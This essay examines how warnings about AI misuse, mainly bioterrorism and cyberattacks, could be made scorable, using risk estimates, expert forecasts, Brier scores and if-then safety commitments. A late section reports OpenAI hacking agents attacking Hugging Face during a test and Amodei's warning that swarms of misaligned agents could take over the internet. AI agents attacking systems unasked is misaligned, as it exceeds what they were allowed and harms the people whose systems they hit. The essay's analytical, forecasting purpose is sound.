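A yearly chance of 20 percent is far higher than most careful estimates for biological attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group would cause an epidemic. The estimate was 0.15 percent without the AI help in question and 1.0 percent with it, if nobody took further precautions.

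He defined that help in advance with two conditions. A randomised trial would have to show that AI enabled an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. AI would also have to help produce attack plans that an expert panel, like the one in RAND's study, judged satisfactory.

Righetti multiplied estimates of how many people have the relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people it would kill. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and supplied their own numbers.

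| Estimate | Yearly chance without the AI help | Yearly chance with it | 90% range with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.15–13% |
| Reviewers' median | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1–3.3% |

At Righetti's central figure, a decade without such an epidemic would be about 90 percent likely. Quiet years are also slightly less informative than in the simple calculation, because his baseline includes some risk even without the AI help. Three quiet years would lower belief in his higher figure from 50 percent to 49.4 percent. The top of his range is easier to test, since ten quiet years would lower belief in a 13 percent yearly chance from 50 percent to about 20 percent.

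By Righetti's definition, the count has not started, because no published trial has met his first condition. Active Site's 2025 trial found no significant benefit from AI on the core laboratory tasks. His "not yet" is much better than most because he said what would end it.

### Making fewer and vaguer forecasts

In early 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to the crying-wolf charge. The writer had asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and had received none that met the "admittedly high" bar. The search was far from thorough, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of the writer's followers already shared the writer's views. Still, none of the nine misuse warnings from 2022 to 2024 predicted a mass-casualty attack by a given year, which fits the finding.

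The reply did find some mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, on the grounds that they might threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released Llama 2, which exceeded that amount. The reply counted this as a poor policy proposal rather than a failed prediction. That distinction is fair, because someone can want rules for an unlikely danger. But having few failed predictions is not much of an achievement if few of the predictions could have failed.

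The reply advised advocates to stress their uncertainty and present policies as precautions, which would make their warnings more accurate. It also suggested making fewer and less specific forecasts, so that advocates would be less open to the charge of crying wolf. This would protect their reputations by removing the information others need to judge them. Three of the nine warnings, from Check Point, the MIT classroom and Gopal's team, cannot be scored, mainly because they had no usable date. If Amodei had followed the advice to be less specific in 2023, nobody could now check whether the capability he warned about arrived on time.

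One reader of *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* thought that people who want to be believed should make predictions that are hard to prove wrong, for instance by giving no timetable. Another replied that listeners ignore such predictions from the start, and that attention goes to people who make unlikely predictions and turn out to be right. Public debate about AI somewhat supports the first reader, since the most quoted line on timing in Amodei's January 2026 essay had no date.

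A better argument for spending less effort on dates is the forum reply's point that a plan for powerful AI in 2027 would differ little from a plan for 2028. Advocates can therefore prepare for an early arrival without insisting on it. In a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *GPT2 five years on*, Clark similarly prefers a few policies that would be good "in all futures" to a confident bet on one risk. Better disease surveillance fits this approach because it would be useful even if AI never helped a terrorist. But whether a ban on open-weight models is worth its drawbacks depends heavily on when those models become dangerous, so the case for a ban can't set dates aside.

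The post does not entirely follow the advice. It says that if AI able to disempower humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf. This sets a deadline of early 2035, which makes the post more useful.

### Warnings as insurance

A warning can also be worth giving when the disaster will probably not happen, just as a household can be right to insure against a fire that never comes. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* gives an example in which losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm. It is then worth accepting as many as 99 false alarms to prevent one attack, so an alarm is justified whenever the chance of a wolf is above about 1 percent.

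In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers stop listening after two false alarms, and the wolf comes on the third day. The boy had done nothing wrong, because if each alarm carried a 5 percent chance of a wolf, the first two would both be false about 90 percent of the time. But sixty false alarms in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time if his estimates were right, so by then the villagers could fairly complain that he was probably exaggerating. They can learn this only because he gives a number and raises the alarm often. People who warn of an AI-enabled pandemic rarely give a number, and the event is too rare for anyone to build a comparable record.

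The insurance argument also assumes that whoever raises the alarm has the same interests as the people who respond. One reader imagined a shepherd who would lose a hundred times the cost of an alarm, while his neighbours would lose only ten times as much as an alarm costs. The twentieth false alarm might still be worthwhile for him but not for them. Much of the burden of AI restrictions falls on researchers and small companies. Clark adds that governments seldom give up a power, so a false alarm that leads to a law may burden people long after the fear has passed.

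Righetti's estimate shows how large a reasonable premium could be. He put the added risk at about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he valued at roughly $100 billion. A safeguard that removed a fifth of that risk would be worth up to $20 billion a year. The reviewers' median figures imply about 6,000 added deaths, which would halve the safeguard's value. If the true risk is near the bottom of Righetti's range, the same safeguard could be a waste of money.

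Years without a disaster cannot settle which of these is right. Under the insurance argument, a warner can concede that the disaster is less likely than before but still call for the same precautions by claiming that it would be larger. A 1 percent yearly chance of a million deaths and a 0.001 percent chance of a billion both come to 10,000 expected deaths a year. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* warns against this "plausible deniability for arbitrarily many alarms" and suggests scoring people's predictions over time.

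Some of the numbers behind an estimate like Righetti's are easier to check than the total. A laboratory trial can measure how many science graduates are able to make a harmless virus with AI, but not how many would want to make a dangerous one. Righetti assumed that about three in every hundred million people with science or engineering degrees would try each year, and that AI would raise this to six. If the true figures were ten times lower for everyone, the yearly risk would be about ten times lower too.

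## How to write a misuse warning that can be scored

People can check parts of Righetti's estimate because he said in advance what would count as dangerous AI help and how likely he thought an epidemic would then be. Anyone who issues a warning could do the same, though it takes a few more sentences and gives critics something definite to hold against the author later.

### The eight parts

The warning should name the actor, because AI may help a graduate student a great deal and a school leaver not at all. It should describe the harm and its size, since an attack that kills fifty people and a pandemic are very different predictions. It should also state how much AI has to contribute, because otherwise any attack by somebody who once asked a chatbot a question would count.

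The warning needs an end date and a probability. If the author thinks safeguards would change the outcome, the warning should specify which ones. Someone other than the author should decide whether the forecast came true, using resolution criteria fixed beforehand. The author should also state what they will concede if the forecast fails, for instance that the threat model was wrong or that a law they proposed is no longer justified. Otherwise, they can accept a bad score and still claim that the danger is only delayed.

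Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety policies for AI companies in 2023, defined two of these parts with unusual precision in the notes to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The malicious actor he describes probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. In his definition, AI becomes dangerous when its advice gives this person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, which he suggested could mean "greater than 10 percent". He left open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

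### The Senate forecast, rewritten

Karnofsky's definitions help show what Amodei's 2023 forecast would have looked like with all eight parts. Everything in the right-hand column except the date is illustrative, including the 60 percent.

| Part | Senate testimony, July 2023 | Illustrative version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A wider range of people | Someone with a college education but no training in biology, $50,000 and six months |
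| Harm and its size | A large-scale biological attack | Release of a pathogen that could kill at least 100,000 people |
| AI's contribution | All the missing pieces | Raises the chance of success from under 1% with the internet alone to over 10% |
| End date | Two to three years | 25 July 2026 |
| Probability | "Substantial" | 60% |
| Safeguards | No "appropriate guardrails" | The forecast concerns a model with its safeguards removed |
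| Who decides | Nobody named | An outside panel, appointed in 2023 |
| Concession | None | Amodei would call the forecast wrong, not early, and stop citing it in support of new laws |

The illustrative version is more likely to turn out false than the original warning. It would fail if AI raised this person's chance of success to only 5 percent, although a reader might still think the original warning had been fair. An author who objects to that can set a lower threshold, as long as they do so before the results come in.

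### The Brier score

The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A 60 percent forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

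The outside panel would still need to know what evidence to accept. Nobody can ethically run the full experiment, so the panel would have to rely on a substitute, and the score would depend on which substitute it used.

| What counts as success | Outcome | Score for a 60% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer treats a model as having reached its biological threshold | Happened in May 2025 | 0.16 |
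| A controlled trial shows that AI makes novices much better at biology problems on a computer | Happened in February 2026 | 0.16 |
| A controlled laboratory trial, published by the deadline, shows uplift | Did not happen | 0.36 |
| A laboratory trial published by the end of 2027 shows uplift with models released by the deadline | Not yet known | None yet |

The forecast therefore does better or worse than a coin flip depending on a choice that the 2023 testimony left open. A warning should also specify more than a "controlled trial". The novices in the February 2026 trial by Zhang and colleagues worked entirely on computers, but a warning about people making viruses should require a trial in which participants do the laboratory work.

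The third rule is strict, perhaps unfairly, because it counts a lack of suitable trials as evidence that the capability is missing. Waiting until the end of 2027 is fairer to the forecaster and still sets a final date.

The Brier score also rewards people for giving their real opinion. If a forecaster believes the chance is 60 percent and says so, their expected score is 0.24. If they say 90 percent to get a Senate committee's attention, they will score 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.33. But 0.24 is only slightly better than the 0.25 a coin flipper would get, so one forecast is very weak evidence of anyone's skill. It would take several hundred forecasts like this to show reliably that a person who says 60 percent knows more than someone who always says 50.

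### Forecasts that depend on a capability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, is a good model for warnings about rare catastrophes. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change in 13 scenarios for what AI might be able to do by early 2026, and what difference safeguards would make.

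| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, developers would have to keep leading models closed and make their restrictions harder to get round, and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove most of the added risk, even if AI could turn half of all non-experts into competent virus makers.

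This design lets people score the pieces separately. The participants also predicted when AI would reach each capability, and their median answer for matching the team of virologists was after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median forecast was more than five years too late, which counts against the accusation that experts exaggerate the pace of AI.

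Enabling half of all non-experts to produce influenza is a far more direct danger than a high score on a written test, yet the median conditional estimate for it was slightly lower. The experts may have raised their estimate for the test score because they read it as a sign that AI in general was moving much faster than they expected. Alternatively, medians this small may be too noisy to rank.

The condition for the 1.5 percent estimate has been met since April 2025, so the median expert, taken literally, should now put the risk for 2028 at 1.5 percent. A later survey by the same institute gives some reason to doubt that experts would. Parry and colleagues questioned a different panel after the o3 result was public, and its median was 0.3 percent for a slightly broader event. Some panelists may not have known about o3, and developers had added safeguards by then, but people may also overestimate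 how much a piece of news will change their minds.

That panel underestimated AI's test scores but expected far more beginners to succeed in the laboratory with AI than did. A warning that refers only to "dangerous biological capability" could therefore look too cautious when judged by test scores and alarmist when judged by laboratory results.

When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a trial in which half the participants completed the core laboratory tasks, the median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak was 1.3 percent, almost the same as the 1.25 percent in the earlier survey. Forecasters seem to think that success in the laboratory matters, even if they disagree about how likely it is.

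### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's main proposal, the if-then commitment, does not include a date. A developer promises that *if* a model has a certain capability, *then* certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not ready. In his example, the capability is giving useful advice to the malicious actor described above. A developer whose model could do that would have to release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

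People who expect the capability next year and people who never expect it can both accept an if-then commitment, because the sceptics think it will require little beyond testing. That is an advantage over arguing about timelines. But the Carnegie Endowment paper pointed out that a developer has to predict when the capability will arrive so that the protections are ready in time. The commitment therefore reduces the need for a dated forecast when agreeing on a policy, but not when carrying it out.

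Karnofsky also recommended a buffer, so that protections start when tests suggest the capability is near rather than clearly present. Developers did this in 2025. An announcement that triggers safeguards early can't also be a good test of a forecast, which should count as fulfilled only once the event has happened. In December 2024, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) extended the approach to six possible capabilities that might justify such commitments.

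By February 2026, Anthropic had run a company policy based on this principle for more than two years. Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards, but that the capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Quick biology tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high, and newer models were available before the laboratory trials produced results.

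Anthropic responded by separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also introduced non-binding public safety goals and will grade its own progress toward them. This is more honest than leaving a promise on paper that the company no longer expects to keep. It is also a step backwards for anyone who wanted an outsider to decide whether Anthropic had met its own conditions.

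Karnofsky, who worked at Anthropic by then, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that one original goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that the embarrassment of falling short would be enough to do this without ironclad promises. A critic in the LessWrong discussion replied that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time", and said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding.

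Karnofsky answered that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses, and the 2024 paper does suggest one, for use when a rival without such commitments is close to building more capable models. Forecasters can use escape clauses too. An author might reasonably state in advance that a forecast is void if a war halts chip production, but adding that clause after the deadline has passed is another way of moving the date.

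### Three warnings from 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint warning. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that leading AI models will probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." It is a misuse warning because it also says that AI makes things easier for malicious actors.

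On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which is also mainly about misuse, describes a "limited window" for strengthening defences and predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". It lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

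The third warning is about AI agents that attack without anyone asking them to, so it concerns loss of control and does not belong in a tally of misuse forecasts. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported that on 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of these agents could be capable of taking over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

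His example was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*, about 700 agents took part. The open letter came out the day after OpenAI's full report on the incident, so the two subjects are easy to confuse.

| Part | Five Eyes, June | Open letter, August | Amodei, September |
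|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Malicious actors" | Attackers in general | Misaligned AI agents |
| Harm and its size | Faster and more complex attacks, no size | Far more attacks, no size | Control of the internet, hundreds of billions of dollars |
| AI's contribution | Lowers barriers, adds speed | "AI-enabled", not defined | AI carries out the attack |
| End date | "Months" | "The coming months" | Between March and September 2027 |
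| Probability | None | None, "will" | None, "could" |
| Safeguards | No condition | No clear condition | Applies only to damage after the first 6–12 months |
| Who decides | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Concession | None | None | None |

The Five Eyes statement is the hardest to score. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took "months" to mean the time until models with advanced hacking skills become publicly available, but the word could equally mean the time until hacking itself changes. Since June, OpenAI has rated a model Critical for cybersecurity and Google has reported an AI system attacking real targets by itself, so the agencies could say they were right. A critic could reply that Orange's count of extortion incidents was still close to its old trend in September. The statement also uses no terms from the British probability scale, although it was signed by Richard Horne,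 whose agency had attached them to its 2024 forecasts.

The open letter is worded more confidently but is hardly more precise. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that organisations had only months to prepare, although the letter gives a timeframe only for the growth in attacks. TechInformed noted that the letter also sets no deadlines or spending commitments for the companies that signed it. Many of these companies sell the defensive tools they urge everyone to use.

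Both documents are calls to action addressed to busy managers, and their advice is sensible. An organisation should install security fixes quickly whether or not AI attacks surge by Christmas. But if the surge comes, neither document should count as an accurate forecast, because there was little risk of it being proved wrong.

Amodei's warning is the most precise of the three, with a usable date and a rough figure for damage. Its main gap is that it doesn't clearly define the event. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says the useful question is "what 'take over' means operationally". The internet runs on so many different networks that a single takeover of the whole is hard to picture. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, added that a swarm of AI agents needs costly computing power,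 whereas an ordinary botnet runs on other people's machines.

Other experts found the damage more plausible than the takeover. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, thought that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. If that happened in May 2027, Amodei would have been right about the amount of damage but wrong about the takeover of the internet. He could fix this by forecasting the two separately, each with its own probability. He would also need to say whether a test on a closed network would count, because he wrote that a swarm could be *capable* of this, and a test on the real internet could cause the harm he warned about.

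Sabin mixed the two kinds of danger when weighing the warning, citing criminals' use of AI agents as a reason Amodei could be right. Those cases show that agents can hack, but they provide little evidence about whether agents will do so against their developers' wishes.

### Rare events, secrets and disputed causes

Even a warning with all eight parts can be hard to score if the event is rare. Suppose one forecaster gives the 2028 epidemic a 0.3 percent chance and another gives it 1.5 percent. If it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225. Both scores are almost perfect, although the second forecaster thinks the epidemic is five times as likely. The practical solution is to add forecasts about earlier steps, such as a test score or a laboratory trial result, which people can settle within a year or two. A forecaster who is repeatedly wrong about these steps deserves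 less trust about the epidemic.

Secrecy is a more awkward problem, since the best evidence about a biological danger may be unsafe to publish. A forecaster could give the full criteria to an outside reviewer beforehand, and the reviewer could later announce only whether the model met them. The public would still have to trust the reviewer, but that is better than having to trust the forecaster. Anthropic already has a similar policy. It publishes regular risk reports with some passages removed, and outside experts must see a fuller version in certain circumstances. In February 2026 its models did not yet require such a review, but the company was running pilots.

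Disputes about causes are common in cybersecurity, where Anthropic and Orange have described AI's role in extortion very differently. Forecasters can partly avoid these disputes by predicting a number that doesn't depend on the cause. If Orange's count reaches about 10,000 in 2026 and grows at its old rate, it will be around 13,600 in 2027. The signers of the open letter could have given a probability that the 2027 count would pass 18,000. A jump that large might still come from a new criminal gang, so they would also need a separate forecast about AI's share, and a rule for what happens if investigators can't agree. Biology has the same problem, because the outbreak forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so a leak unrelated to AI would count as the predicted event.

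A warning is hardest to score when it leads people to prevent the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose, and he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a single probability of harm combines a forecast about technology with a guess about what companies and governments will do after hearing the forecast.

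A warner can partly solve this by giving two probabilities, one with safeguards and one without, as the institute's experts did with their 0.4 and 1.25 percent. Only one of the two situations will occur, so only one of the forecasts can be scored, but testers can still score the capability claim by removing the safeguards. To make the rest of the warning scorable, the warner could say beforehand what would count as successful prevention, such as a certain number of serious attempts that the safeguards blocked and that the unrestricted model could have helped. If the safeguards go in and almost nobody tries to get past them, the warner probably overestimated how many people wanted to misuse the model.
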